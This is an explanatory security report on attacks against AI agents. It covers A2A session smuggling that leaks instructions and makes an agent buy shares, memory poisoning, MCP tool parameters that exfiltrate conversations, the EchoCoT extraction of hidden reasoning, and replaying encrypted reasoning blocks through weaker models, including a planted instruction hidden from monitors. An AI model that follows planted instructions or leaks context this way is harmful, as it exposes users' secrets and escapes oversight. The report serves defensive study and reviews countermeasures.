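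In the demonstration, a user's financial assistant delegated a request for market news to a research assistant that the attacker controlled. Before returning the news, the research assistant sent messages of its own. In one test, it asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its system instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other test, the research assistant sent extra processing requirements, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for.

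Unit 42 saw these exchanges in a developer's interface that displays every step. An ordinary user would probably have seen only the request and the market news. The attack works only if the victim's agent connects to a malicious one, and Unit 42 had not seen anyone use it outside the laboratory. As in its sampling study, Unit 42 gives no success rate.

Another small experiment suggests that repeating a prompt helps an attacker. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an A2A system in which a main agent and its subagents had to protect sensitive information. A prompt that failed in all five attempts succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times.

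MCP permits servers to keep history and run models. Unit 42 says MCP does not allow session smuggling because servers usually do neither, which is true of the unit converter. But a developer can put a model behind an MCP tool and use a state handle to connect one call with the next. A tool result can also contain an instruction to call again with more details, and the agent would then answer from its full conversation, much as in A2A. The risk is greater in A2A because long exchanges between agents are normal there, so one more question attracts little attention.

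### Text that outlasts the job

When the pump report is finished, the host can discard both agents' conversations, but anything the agents saved remains, including any report that quotes a hostile ticket. Many assistants also have a long-term memory that stores facts, preferences and summaries for later use. If the company's agents share one memory, a sentence the research agent saved from the ticket on Monday can reach the reporting agent on Friday, even if someone has since deleted the ticket.

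*MemHarmBench* (2026) gives an example in which an agent reads a note containing a planted instruction and saves the instruction to memory. Someone then removes the note. In a later session, the user asks for a routine expense summary. The summary is correct except that it names the wrong company as the payment recipient. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a detector that examines one turn at a time can't examine the saved text and the later action together. The text may look harmless when the agent saves it, and nothing visible links the later action to an outsider.

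In April 2026, Chu found no benchmark for attacks that continue across sessions, but several have appeared since. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of about 50% on two agents. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems on 155 series of jobs in areas such as banking and travel. Each system retrieves seemingly relevant entries before a job and stores a record of it afterwards. The researchers planted text once, in a single tool result, and measured its influence only in later jobs.

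All five systems were susceptible, although the effects varied considerably. When a second model refined the planted text for a particular memory system, attack success increased by roughly 2% to 31%. Yang and colleagues also traced how the text survived. Sometimes the system retrieved the original entry again. In other cases, the agent acted on that entry, and the record of its actions became a new entry containing the same instruction. Deleting the original may therefore leave copies behind.

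Claude Code and Codex can keep their instructions and notes in ordinary text files. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found it difficult to make either tool overwrite these files with untrusted external content. But when the researchers put hostile text into the files directly, it could affect the current session and later ones. Success rates depended heavily on the model and the attacker's goal. An attacker may be able to get text into such a file without the agent's help, because people often copy ready-made instruction files from public repositories.

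The two studies differ in how text gets into memory. The coding tools had to choose to edit a file they treated as important, and they mostly declined. The systems in MemoryDojo automatically process a record of every job, including tool output, so the agent can't refuse. If the pump company's assistant works that way, a customer's ticket can enter its memory just because an agent read it.

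## Reasoning and conversation history leaked through tool calls

Tool calls also carry text out of the context. When the reporting agent converts a pressure, its model writes the values for the call and the unit converter receives them. MCP's designers did not want servers to read the whole conversation, but the protocol does not stop the model from copying the conversation into one of those values.

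### How a model fills in a tool call

When a model calls a tool, it follows the tool's schema, which can explain what belongs in each input. The model can take the input values from anywhere in its context, including a ticket, a contract, the system message or its own earlier reasoning.

Agents would be much less useful without this freedom. *AgentRaft* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a model reads a file with one tool, picks out the relevant part and puts it into a call to another tool, such as one that sends email. Even without an attacker, the model may pick out more than the user wanted to send. *ToolMinimize* (2026) found an average of 5.88 pieces of sensitive information in each ordinary tool call, about 3.7 of which the task did not need. Medical details appeared in calls about travel and work.

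The host can't track the values after sending them to a tool. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out that neither the host nor the model can usually see a tool's code, so a malicious tool can forward its inputs to someone else. The converter could forward the values and still return the right pressure.

### Two demonstrations from 2025

In April 2025, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* presented a poisoned tool description that stayed inactive until the user typed a common phrase. The model then sent the whole conversation to the malicious server as a tool-call argument. An attacker could also choose a trigger such as a number formatted like a bank account number, so that the tool would act only when there was valuable data to steal. This makes the attack harder to notice than one that misuses every call, and one installation could collect conversations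 for months.

A month later, *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* (Pearcy, 2025), from the security company HiddenLayer, showed that an attacker might not need a poisoned description. Pearcy took a tool that adds two numbers and gave it extra inputs that its code did not need. The tool's description mentioned only addition, but the names of the extra inputs indicated what the attacker wanted. Claude Desktop, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, filled them in with the conversation so far, the system prompt, the model's reasoning, or the inputs and outputs of earlier calls to other servers' tools, depending on the name. Pearcy then had the tool send some of this to an outside address.

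Pearcy compared the extracted reasoning with the reasoning that Claude displayed and found them very similar. Claude is therefore unlikely to have invented the extracted text, though the comparison does not prove that it was an exact copy. Users could already choose to display this reasoning, so the test did not show that an attacker could extract reasoning that a provider was trying to hide. Pearcy gave no success rate and mentioned that the responses varied between attempts.

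HiddenLayer soon tested other models. In *Beyond MCP*, McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025) obtained system prompts from GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models. They typed made-up tool definitions into the user's message instead of connecting real tools, so the user received the prompts rather than a server operator. The results suggest that many models of the time readily filled in whatever a schema named, but they don't show that an MCP server could have collected the answers.

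All these models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a direct retest of either attack on current ones. In related tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, attacks on the values in a tool call worked best, but the newest Claude models resisted almost all attacks. Attacks have also become less direct. *ContextLeak* (2026) uses a language model to write tool names and descriptions that make information from the context seem necessary for a correct result, without openly telling the agent to share it. It is reasonable to assume that some current models still leak in this way, but we can't tell which from the 2025 posts.

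### Tools that record thoughts

Some MCP servers collect reasoning openly because that is their purpose. The *Sequential Thinking* server is meant to help a model work through a problem in steps. According to *Sequential Thinking MCP Server*, a directory's copy of its documentation, the tool's inputs include the current thinking step and whether more steps will follow. A newer server, described in pkg.go.dev's *Critical Thinking* (2026), also requires each call to include the model's confidence, its assumptions, a critique and a counter-argument, with no way to opt out.

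The model writes new text for such a tool. That text may repeat what the model worked out in its hidden reasoning, but the tool does not read the hidden reasoning itself. If the pump company's research agent used such a tool while comparing a complaint with a supplier's contract, the tool's server would probably receive parts of the contract.

The risk depends on where the server runs. A local copy can keep the thoughts on the company's own machine, but Smithery's *Sequential Thinking* is also available at a remote address. An employee could switch between the two without noticing a change in the assistant's behavior. The company should treat a remote thinking tool as a service that receives confidential documents, even if its operator is honest.

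### Why hidden reasoning survives a tool call

Providers generally discard hidden reasoning at the end of a turn, which runs from a user's message to the model's final answer. When the user writes again, the model sees the earlier messages and answers but not the reasoning behind them. If the user asks it to repeat that reasoning, it therefore writes a new explanation.

A tool call interrupts a turn without ending it. The model's earlier reasoning stays in the context until the final answer because the model needs it to use the tool's result.

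Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EchoCoT*, published in August, used this to extract hidden reasoning. Their attacker is an ordinary API user who supplies both the question and a tool for recording thoughts:

1. The model works out the answer in hidden reasoning and calls the tool, usually with a short and tidy account.
2. The attacker, who controls the tool's result, rejects this account and asks for a fuller one.
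3. The original reasoning is still in the context, so the model can copy it into the next call.
4. The attacker reads the new account and can ask once more before letting the model answer.

Unlike attacks that replay encrypted reasoning blocks, this attack needs no second model to reveal the text. The model was required to record its thoughts, so the extracted reasoning may differ from what it would have written for the question alone. The difference is probably modest, since the final answers agreed in 84% to 93% of cases.

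### Why matching length is weak evidence

On a closed model, the attacker can't compare the extracted text with the original. But providers report how many reasoning tokens they charge for, so Qu and colleagues compare lengths:

length error = |extracted tokens / reported tokens − 1|

The longest extraction, from Gemini 2.5, had 33,463 tokens. The API had reported 32,948, so the length error was about 1.6%.

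The two counts are very close, but 33,463 tokens of any other text would have given the same length error. The researchers did not have Gemini's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so the two counts come from different tokenizers and even a perfect copy might not have had an error of zero. The attack also keeps the attempt closest to the reported length, which partly explains the small error.

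### Tests where the reasoning is known

Qu and colleagues have much stronger evidence from three models whose reasoning they could read: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-Plus and GLM-5.2. They hid the true reasoning from the attacker and used it only to score the results. Their strictest text measure is the share of the original tokens that reappear in exactly matching stretches, with insertions or gaps allowed between the stretches.

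An extraction succeeds at the 90% level if the length error is at most 10% and at least 90% of the tokens match. At the 99% level, these limits are 1% and 99%. The table gives the success rates of the best version of the attack on 360 questions. A question counts as a failure if the model never called the tool.

| Model | 99% level | 95% level | 90% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.1% | 61.9% | 66.4% |
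| GLM-5.2 | 31.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 22.8% | 27.5% | 30.8% |

In one extraction from DeepSeek, the original had 21,106 tokens and the copy 21,109. Only three of 1,132 lines differed, and only in the notation for mathematical symbols. A model that solved the problem again would not reproduce a text of that length so closely.

Two further tests show that the successful extractions were copies of the original reasoning. No extraction reached the 90% level on the first tool call, before the attacker had asked for a fuller account. When the researchers removed the hidden reasoning from the context after that call, the success rate fell to zero on all three models.

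The attack still failed often, most commonly because the extracted text was too short. On DeepSeek, it succeeded 32% of the time when the reasoning was longer than 16,000 tokens, compared with 59–86% for shorter reasoning. On three other sets of questions, it succeeded 64–80% of the time on DeepSeek but 12–37% on Qwen.

The paper's breakdown of these failures implies that when an extraction had about the right length, it also had the right text in roughly 97% of cases for DeepSeek, 92% for GLM and 78% for Qwen. A matching length is therefore fairly good evidence of matching text, at least for models that tend to copy. But only the provider can calculate this figure for a closed model, and a model trained to protect its reasoning may paraphrase more often.

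### What came out of the closed models

Qu and colleagues tried a strengthened version of the attack on five closed models, with 400 questions each. When the provider returned a summary of the hidden reasoning and the extraction had a length error of at most 30%, they also had another model split the summary into separate claims and check whether the extracted text supported each one.

| Model | Length error up to 10% | Length error 10–30% | Summary claims supported |
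|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 36.5% | 22.0% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 32.0% | 29.8% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 19.3% | 10.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 68.5% | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.0% | 65.8% | 99.4% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because correct solutions to the same equation share many claims, so a new solution could also support most of a summary. The researchers also measured how many of the summary's words appeared in the extracted text, but on the open models this measure correlated only moderately with the true overlap (0.53).

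The Claude results are particularly hard to interpret. The longest extractions from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were both about 15% shorter than the reported length. The models may have left something out, or the substitute tokenizer may count fewer tokens than Anthropic's.

Some extracted texts contained things that rarely appear in a finished answer. For example, Gemini 3.5's text on a chemistry question included a simulated Google search, then switched to Chinese in an attempt to recall a textbook. Such passages suggest real hidden reasoning, though a model can also imitate the style. The attack probably recovered some original reasoning from these closed models, because it works the same way on open models, but the study can't establish how much. For OpenAI's models, the study reports fragments and what appears to be o4-mini's system prompt, but no complete extraction.

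A malicious MCP server is in a similar position to this attacker, since it also writes a tool's description and results and receives its arguments. Qu and colleagues did not test an attack by such a server, which would be harder because the unit converter's author doesn't write the employee's request or see the provider's token count. The host may also show the employee each call, and a converter that receives thousands of words should look odd.

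### Original reasoning or a reconstruction

Lu, Tsai and colleagues (*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, June 2026) gave the target model a prompt containing worked examples in which another model's reasoning appeared as part of the visible answer, and the target model continued the pattern. They used no working tools.

The evaluation compares three texts: the model's hidden reasoning under normal conditions, its hidden reasoning during the attack, and the reasoning it shows the attacker. It measures their similarity with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. For Qwen3-14B, the reasoning shown to the attacker scored 0.618 against the hidden reasoning from the attack and 0.322 against the normal hidden reasoning. This suggests that the model copied some of its hidden reasoning from the attack into what it showed the attacker.

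Another of their tests gives evidence against copying. They ran the attack several times on each question and compared the visible text with the hidden reasoning from the same run and from other runs. If the model were copying, the similarity score should be much higher for the same run. For Qwen3-14B, it was 0.197 for the same run and 0.181 for other runs, whose reasoning the model could not have copied. Both scores are also far below the 0.618 from the other experiment, so the two experiments are hard to reconcile. When Qu and colleagues tried the method on their three open models, it reached their 90% level in less than 2% of cases on the main test. Most of the method's output is probably a reconstruction, perhaps with copied passages.

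The third study, *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026), published in September, switched off the models' built-in reasoning and required each model to start by calling a tool with a free-text input. The model then worked through the problem in that input. Since there was no hidden reasoning to recover, the text was new, visible reasoning rather than a copy or reconstruction.

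This new reasoning helped the models find the answer, so it was not just an explanation invented afterwards. On 80 competition math problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 25.0% without reasoning, 91.3% with the tool and 97.5% with its built-in reasoning. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 were 72.5%, 85.0% and 86.3%.

Luo and colleagues also compared the tool's text with the built-in reasoning on two open models. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the ROUGE-L score between the two was 0.188, compared with 0.198 between two separate samples of built-in reasoning on the same problem. The tool's text is therefore a fair example of how the model reasons, but it can't show what the model thought on a particular occasion. The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish that the text from closed models reflects their internal reasoning.

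GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception because users can't switch off its built-in reasoning. At the lowest reasoning setting, with a suitable tool description, the API reported no hidden reasoning tokens for 93.75% of the problems. At the highest setting tested, this was true of only 7 of 47 problems, so some of the reasoning remained hidden.

The method failed completely on Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Opus 5 refused to use the tool in this way, although it would show its reasoning for the same question when asked directly. The API rejected the method's required settings for both Fable models, so those failures provide little evidence of how the models would respond to an attack like EchoCoT, which leaves built-in reasoning switched on.

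A rival that wants training data has less reason to care whether a text is the original reasoning or a reconstruction. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on visible reasoning from Qwen3-14B, and its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 71.0% to 75.8%. Training on the answers alone reduced the score to 25.5%. They also trained a larger model on text from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and its score on the same test rose from 77.9% to 81.9%, though they did not know how closely that text matched Gemini's hidden reasoning. The distinction also matters little to the pump company, because a reconstruction can still leak a contract by quoting it.

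### Defences against EchoCoT

Qu and colleagues tested several defences on 100 questions for each of the three open models. The table shows average success rates at the 90% level. An adaptive attacker adjusts the attack to the defence.

| Defence | Original attack | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | Not applicable |
| Delete the reasoning after the first tool call | 0% | Not tested |
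| System prompt that forbids revealing reasoning | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| Hide the number of reasoning tokens | 14.7% | 30.3% |
| Hide all token counts | 12.0–15.0% | Not tested |
| Report an inaccurate number of reasoning tokens | 13.0–17.0% | Not tested |

Deleting the reasoning works because it leaves nothing to copy, but it would prevent the model from continuing its work after a tool call. An instruction in the system prompt is the best practical option, although the adaptive attack still succeeded in 29% of cases on DeepSeek. Because the attacker is the API's customer and normally writes the system prompt, the provider would have to add this instruction where the customer can't remove it.

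Hiding the number of reasoning tokens is less useful because the attacker can estimate it from the total on the bill. Hiding every count would prevent this, but honest customers could no longer check what they are paying for. These measures mainly make it harder for the attacker to tune the attack and recognise the best copy, and they leave the reasoning in the context. The test of inaccurate counts assumed that the attacker did not know the counts were inaccurate, which is optimistic for a defence that a provider would use on all its customers.

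Lu and colleagues found that defensive prompts barely changed the share of responses with readable reasoning. Training the model to resist injected instructions worked better. For Qwen3-14B, the score comparing visible and hidden reasoning fell from 0.482 in the comparable undefended test to 0.154. But the model's final answer under attack also matched the expected one less often (13.3% instead of 33.8%), so some of the protection may have come from worse responses.

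### Checking what a tool asks for

A host can prevent some leaks before the model writes anything, because a tool's schema shows what the tool will receive. A unit converter, for example, needs only a number and two units, so a free-text field in its schema is a reason to investigate before installing it.

HiddenLayer advised blocking tools with unused parameters. That would have stopped the addition tool, but a host can't apply the rule to a remote server, whose code it can't see. A malicious developer could also get around the rule by making the tool use the parameter trivially. It is more practical for the host to compare each input with the tool's stated purpose. *COPEX* (2026) includes a separate model that reviews descriptions and schemas before the agent reads them, checking for problems including instructions to the agent and parameters that call for credentials. Such a reviewer can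 still miss a field with a harmless name, particularly if the description gives a plausible reason for including context, as in *ContextLeak*.

Limits enforced in code do not depend on recognising the attacker's wording. For the converter, the host could accept only units from a fixed list, require a number for the value, and reject any call with extra fields. The call would then have almost no room for a contract or the model's reasoning, whatever the tool's author had written. The host has to keep its own copy of the approved schema and check every call against it, because the server could change its version later.

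This works less well for tools that need free text. The ticket tracker can't send a useful reply to a customer if the host allows only numbers, and a thought-recording tool would be useless without a free-text field. Luo and colleagues suggest that providers limit such fields or scan arguments for reasoning, but they tested neither measure and warn that ordinary planning tools may contain similar text. A length limit would stop the tracker from receiving a whole conversation in one reply, but the host has to examine the values to catch shorter leaks. *ToolMinimize* proposes rewriting each call to remove details that the task doesn't need, which could also reduce oversharing when there is no attacker.

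## Hidden reasoning recovered from encrypted blocks

EchoCoT works while a model's hidden reasoning is still in its context. Between requests, the customer's software often holds a copy of that reasoning as an encrypted block. In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green reported in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted blocks from other conversations and accounts. In August, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that this made it possible to read the blocks.

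The weakness was in the model providers' APIs, not in MCP, whose servers normally don't receive these blocks. It still matters to anyone who runs an orchestrator, because the orchestrator stores each agent's history, including these blocks, and sends it back with every request. If the pump company's research agent has reasoned about a supplier's contract, the orchestrator's logs probably contain parts of that contract, encrypted so that nobody at the company can read them.

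### Why the client holds the blocks

To let a model continue after a tool call, the provider can either store the model's earlier reasoning on its own servers or give it to the client to send back. The second kind of API is stateless because the provider does not have to store anything between requests.

OpenAI offers both. A customer can let OpenAI store each response and refer to it by an identifier, or turn storage off, in which case the response includes the encrypted reasoning by default. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible companies that it will keep neither their prompts nor the model's responses after processing a request, so their own software has to carry the reasoning from one request to the next.

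Anthropic, too, gives the block to the client. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each block contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, and the only readable text a customer can get is a summary by a different model. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary and an encrypted copy.

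Blocks also stay useful for longer now. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 did not use reasoning from earlier turns by default, but the GPT-5.6 models use any available reasoning from the whole conversation. Client software therefore has a reason to keep every block, and a long agent run can contain dozens.

### What the encryption guarantees

No provider had described its method in detail by July 2026, but the blocks behave like the output of authenticated encryption, a standard technique that protects a message against both reading and tampering. The provider has a secret key K. To seal some reasoning M, it picks a fresh number N and computes a ciphertext C and a short tag T:

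(C, T) = Seal(K, N, A, M)

A stands for associated data, which is information that need not be secret but that the tag also covers, such as a version number. When the block comes back, the provider computes

Open(K, N, A, C, T) = M, or an error

Without K, the client can't work out M from the block. If anyone changes even one bit of N, A, C or T, decryption returns an error. The provider can therefore be sure that it wrote the reasoning and that nobody has altered it.

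The provider can't be sure that the block has come back from the same customer in the same conversation. An unaltered block passes the check no matter who sends it or how often. If A contains only a version number and a model name, a block that the provider sealed for the pump company will also open in a request from a competitor. Cryptographers call this a replay. To prevent it, the provider has to include the customer and the conversation in A and compare them with those of the new request.

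### Replays across sessions and accounts

Green found the blocks by accident after getting an error about an invalid signature while setting up an agent. Any change to the ciphertext produced an error, but Green could resend old blocks unaltered without one, whether in the same session, in a different session, or from a different account. OpenAI also accepted blocks from one model in a request to another, while Anthropic was stricter.

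Green concluded that each provider probably uses a single key for all its customers. This is likely, but there is another possible explanation. A block's header can contain the identifier of its key, and a server that looks up the key this way without checking which customer it belongs to would open any customer's block, even if the provider had thousands of keys. If a provider does use a single key, a leak of that key would expose the hidden reasoning in every customer's blocks, including those of customers who pay for zero data retention.

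A provider may accept a block that the model then doesn't use. In most of Green's tests, the model showed no sign of having read the replayed reasoning. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, and the number then appeared unprompted in a new session under a different account. So the model could, at least sometimes, read a block from another account. But if Green had told the original session not to reveal something, later sessions mostly followed that instruction too. Green found the project disappointing and published it partly so that someone else could try.

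Green reported the results to both companies. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them, and Green's test scripts arrived too late to change that. Anthropic saw no security implications in replays or side channels, but said it might add a developer warning to its documentation. Green thought this was a fine decision, but advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other sessions and accounts before anyone found a serious use for them.

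### Secrets that leak through length and time

A side channel is a way to learn a secret from how a system behaves, without reading the secret. An outsider can't read an encrypted block but can see its length, how many reasoning tokens the provider charges for, and how long the answer takes.

Green put a secret in a model's application instructions and told the model never to reveal it. Then, posing as a malicious user, Green asked the model to do a long calculation in its reasoning if a certain bit of the secret was 1 and a short one if it was 0. The visible answer was the same in both cases, so the model did not break its instructions, but the amount of reasoning differed. Green ran 80 trials, ten for each bit of one byte, and the amounts of reasoning for ones and zeros differed enough to recover the byte. Response times gave a very similar signal, so the method can also be used against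 an ordinary chatbot whose users never see an encrypted block or a token count.

This is slow, since a 128-bit key would take 1,280 questions at ten trials per bit. A limit on requests would make that tedious, and monitoring might detect it. Green also failed to extract the providers' own system prompts, because the models have none when a developer uses the API directly. When pushed for one, the models made up plausible prompts, which is a good reason to distrust any "leaked" system prompt that nobody has checked.

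The leak comes from the reasoning itself, so better encryption does not help. Hiding token counts, one of the defences against EchoCoT, would leave response times visible. Green suggests that a model would have to decide whether a question is permissible before reasoning about it, but that decision often needs reasoning too. An easier solution for application developers is to keep passwords and keys out of the context.

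### A weaker model as the decoder

Panfilov and colleagues tested the three largest providers in early July 2026. Blocks worked in other sessions and for other users. Whether they worked in other models depended on the provider:

- **Anthropic.** Every Claude model tested could read every other's blocks, except those of Claude Fable 5, which only Fable 5 could read.
- **OpenAI.** The GPT-5.6 models could read each other's blocks and those of the older models tested. The older models could read only their own.
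- **Google.** Every Gemini model tested could read every other's blocks.

Companies have good reasons to allow this, since a customer may want to start a job with an expensive model and finish it with a cheap one without losing the reasoning. But providers train their strongest models hardest to keep their reasoning private, and often protect cheaper ones less. The researchers therefore sent a strong model's block to a weaker model from the same company, which treated the contents as its own earlier reasoning, and prompted it to copy them into its answer. They didn't have to break the encryption, because the provider decrypted the block. The strong model's safeguards didn't apply because it never received the request.

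Anthropic's weakest model complied with one fixed request throughout the main test, while OpenAI's needed different wording for different blocks, repeated attempts and some workarounds.

To check the copies, the researchers compared their length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported, using 120 programming problems for each model. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three providers, and between 82% and 89% of copies were within 5% of the original length, according to a summary by Panfilov and colleagues. This is a better test than the one for EchoCoT on closed models because both counts came from the same tokenizer. The researchers sent each copy back to the original model and used the provider's token count. For OpenAI's models, picking the best of several attempts may have improved the match. The researchers also acknowledge that a copy of the right length can still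 contain the wrong words.

### What 6,708 published runs contained

Developers often publish complete records of agent runs, for example so that others can reproduce an experiment. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such runs from GitHub and Hugging Face that still contained their encrypted blocks. They decoded 315,320 blocks, an average of 47 per run, and used a language model to search the decoded text for sensitive information.

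Only 0.3% of the blocks contained sensitive data, but these blocks came from 328 runs, or 4.9% of the total. The researchers recovered 704 distinct items from the runs of real users rather than benchmark tests, including 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys, as well as names and addresses.

Of the 704 items, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible chat. The researchers suggest that the model may have taken this information from its memory of earlier sessions, or that the user may have removed it from the visible text before publishing but been unable to remove the hidden copy. Some of the 64 could also be text the decoding model invented. The other 640 are good evidence that the method worked, since a decoder that received only the block could hardly have guessed a long key from someone else's chat.

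Asking an agent to clean up a project was a common cause of leaks. To remove passwords from the files, the model first listed them in its hidden reasoning, and the user then published that reasoning along with the cleaned files.

The 4.9% figure is only a rough estimate for other collections. The sample includes benchmark runs, some of which give the agent invented personal details to use. Private logs probably contain more secrets than runs people chose to publish, as Panfilov and colleagues suggest, but nobody has measured this.

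They advise anyone who has shared such a run to treat everything the model reasoned about as disclosed. For the pump company, this would mean replacing any password its agents had seen, even one that never appears in the readable log. It should delete the blocks before sharing any future log, because no redaction tool can search inside them.

Panfilov and colleagues showed that an encrypted block could also carry a planted instruction into another person's session. The model treated the instruction as its own earlier thinking and sent data to an outside server while doing an unrelated task. The instruction did not appear in the visible conversation, so neither the user nor a monitor reading that conversation would have found it. The attack requires the victim to resume a session that came from someone else, which is unusual for most companies but fairly normal in research. The researchers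 showed two examples and gave no success rate.

### Why rivals want the reasoning

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A company might collect thousands of a leading model's answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. An answer gives only the leading model's conclusion, while its reasoning also shows how it divided the problem, which approaches failed and how it checked the result. A model trained on this reasoning can learn these steps directly instead of working them out from the answer.

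Lu and colleagues' training experiments support the same conclusion. Panfilov and colleagues cite another experiment that used GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher. A small model trained on its answers scored 68.4% on a mathematics test, and one trained on reasoning guessed from the answers and summaries scored 76.0%. So hiding the reasoning does not prevent a rival from benefiting from it. Genuine reasoning should be more useful for training than a guess, but Panfilov and colleagues did not train a model on the reasoning they recovered, so they can't say how much more useful it is.

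The researchers estimate that decoding 10,000 long blocks would cost about $720 at the prices of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If the blocks came from published runs, somebody else had already paid for the reasoning, and a provider monitoring its best model for suspicious use would have found none.

The decoded text also let the researchers look for signs of past distillation. They put the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on a problem at the start of another model's reasoning and let that model continue. With Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the final answer then shared more words and phrases with Opus's answer on 29 of 30 problems. Inkling, another open model, hardly changed. Prefixes from Inkling had no significant effect on Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 does not simply imitate any prefix it is given.

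This evidence suggests distillation but, as the researchers rightly say, can't establish it. Thirty problems is a small sample, and the decoded text may contain errors. Kimi K3 could also have picked up Claude's style from the many Claude answers that people have posted online.

### What the providers changed

Panfilov and colleagues reported the attack to the providers before publishing, and all the providers acknowledged the report. By August 2026, the published attack no longer worked on any of the three APIs. In their summary, the researchers attribute this largely to stricter validation, such as including session details in the block so that it works only in its original conversation and with its original model.

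The providers' current rules are looser than that. OpenAI lets models within a family reuse each other's reasoning, so the smallest GPT-5.6 model may still read the largest one's blocks, though not those of GPT-5.5. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* says that every Claude model can read the blocks of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and most other older models. The published attack used a pair of models that Anthropic's rules still allow to share blocks. The attack no longer works, so something other than separating the models must be stopping it, perhaps one of the classifiers Anthropic uses to detect distillation.

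Anthropic has gone further with its newer models. *Preserved thinking*, a notice to customers with the same title as the guide, says the API now checks whether a block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. A separate check on four models, not including Opus 5.5, makes a block unreadable to any account not linked to the one that created it.

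### Ways to stop replays and their costs

| Measure | Protection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reasoning on the provider's servers | The client has no block to lose or replay | Storage, and customers can't combine it with zero data retention |
| Bind blocks to the account | A stolen block is useless to other customers | A change of account loses the reasoning |
| Bind blocks to the model or family | A weaker model can't act as decoder | A change of model loses the reasoning |
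| Bind blocks to the conversation | A block is useless outside its original context | Software can't freely edit earlier messages |
| Revoke blocks or retire old keys | Blocks already in the wrong hands stop working | Old conversations lose their reasoning |
| Delete the reasoning after each turn | No block remains to leak later | The model may have to repeat its work |

Storing the reasoning on the server gives the most complete protection against replays, but the identifier that replaces the encrypted block needs the same ownership check as a state handle. Server storage also makes customers dependent on the provider. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that this dependence prevents them from moving a conversation to another project or continuing it after 30 days.

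Binding blocks to an account needs no storage, because the provider only has to add the account's identifier to the associated data. The binding mainly causes trouble for software between the customer and the provider, such as LiteLLM, a gateway that can spread a company's requests over several accounts. In *Incident Report*, Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) describe how follow-up requests failed in February when LiteLLM sent an OpenAI block to another organisation's account instead of the one that had created it. They fixed this by labelling each block with its original account and sending it back there, even if that account had reached its request limit. The first version of the fix missed responses that arrived in pieces, so some users kept getting errors into March.

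This incident is hard to reconcile with Green's tests three months later, in which OpenAI accepted blocks from another account. OpenAI evidently checked the organisation for some blocks but not others, and neither source explains which. A developer who had seen the error message could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that stolen blocks were harmless.

Customers also rely on moving blocks between cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records several hours in January when blocks from one platform failed on another, and Anthropic advised customers not to mix them. Its newer models ignore a block from an unlinked account, so the request succeeds but the model answers without that reasoning.

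Binding blocks to the conversation affects agents most, because their software often rewrites earlier text. It may replace old messages with a summary to save space, insert reminders, or change the list of tools. If an MCP server such as the unit converter announces a new tool description halfway through a job, and the host swaps it in at the start of the context, every later block fails Anthropic's check. The host then gets an error, or can choose to have the failed blocks removed, which makes the model use more tokens. Anthropic provides ways to add tools or summarise old messages without breaking the blocks, but developers have to adapt their software to use them.

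As a side effect, the check helps protect privacy. If the pump company deletes a password from an old message and continues the conversation, Anthropic's guidance is to remove every block after the first place where the password appeared, since any of them might repeat it. But the API can enforce this only when the conversation is sent back to it, so someone could still publish the log with the blocks inside.

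Panfilov and colleagues propose a looser form of binding, in which each block depends on the block before it instead of on the whole conversation:

τₙ₊₁ = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(τₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

Here τₙ is the reasoning in block n, H is a hash function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, ‖ joins two pieces of text, and the salts are extra values mixed into the hash. The provider puts the result into the next block's associated data, so a stolen block fails unless the attacker also has what came before it. The researchers suggest keeping a small fingerprint of the whole session on the server so a customer can drop old messages or split a conversation in two without invalidating all the remaining blocks.

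This would make theft take more work, but an attacker could still replay a complete conversation in order, as the proposal acknowledges. The proposal also includes an optional rule that the provider should never accept the same block twice, even within a session. That rule seems unworkable because clients of a stateless API resend earlier blocks with every request.

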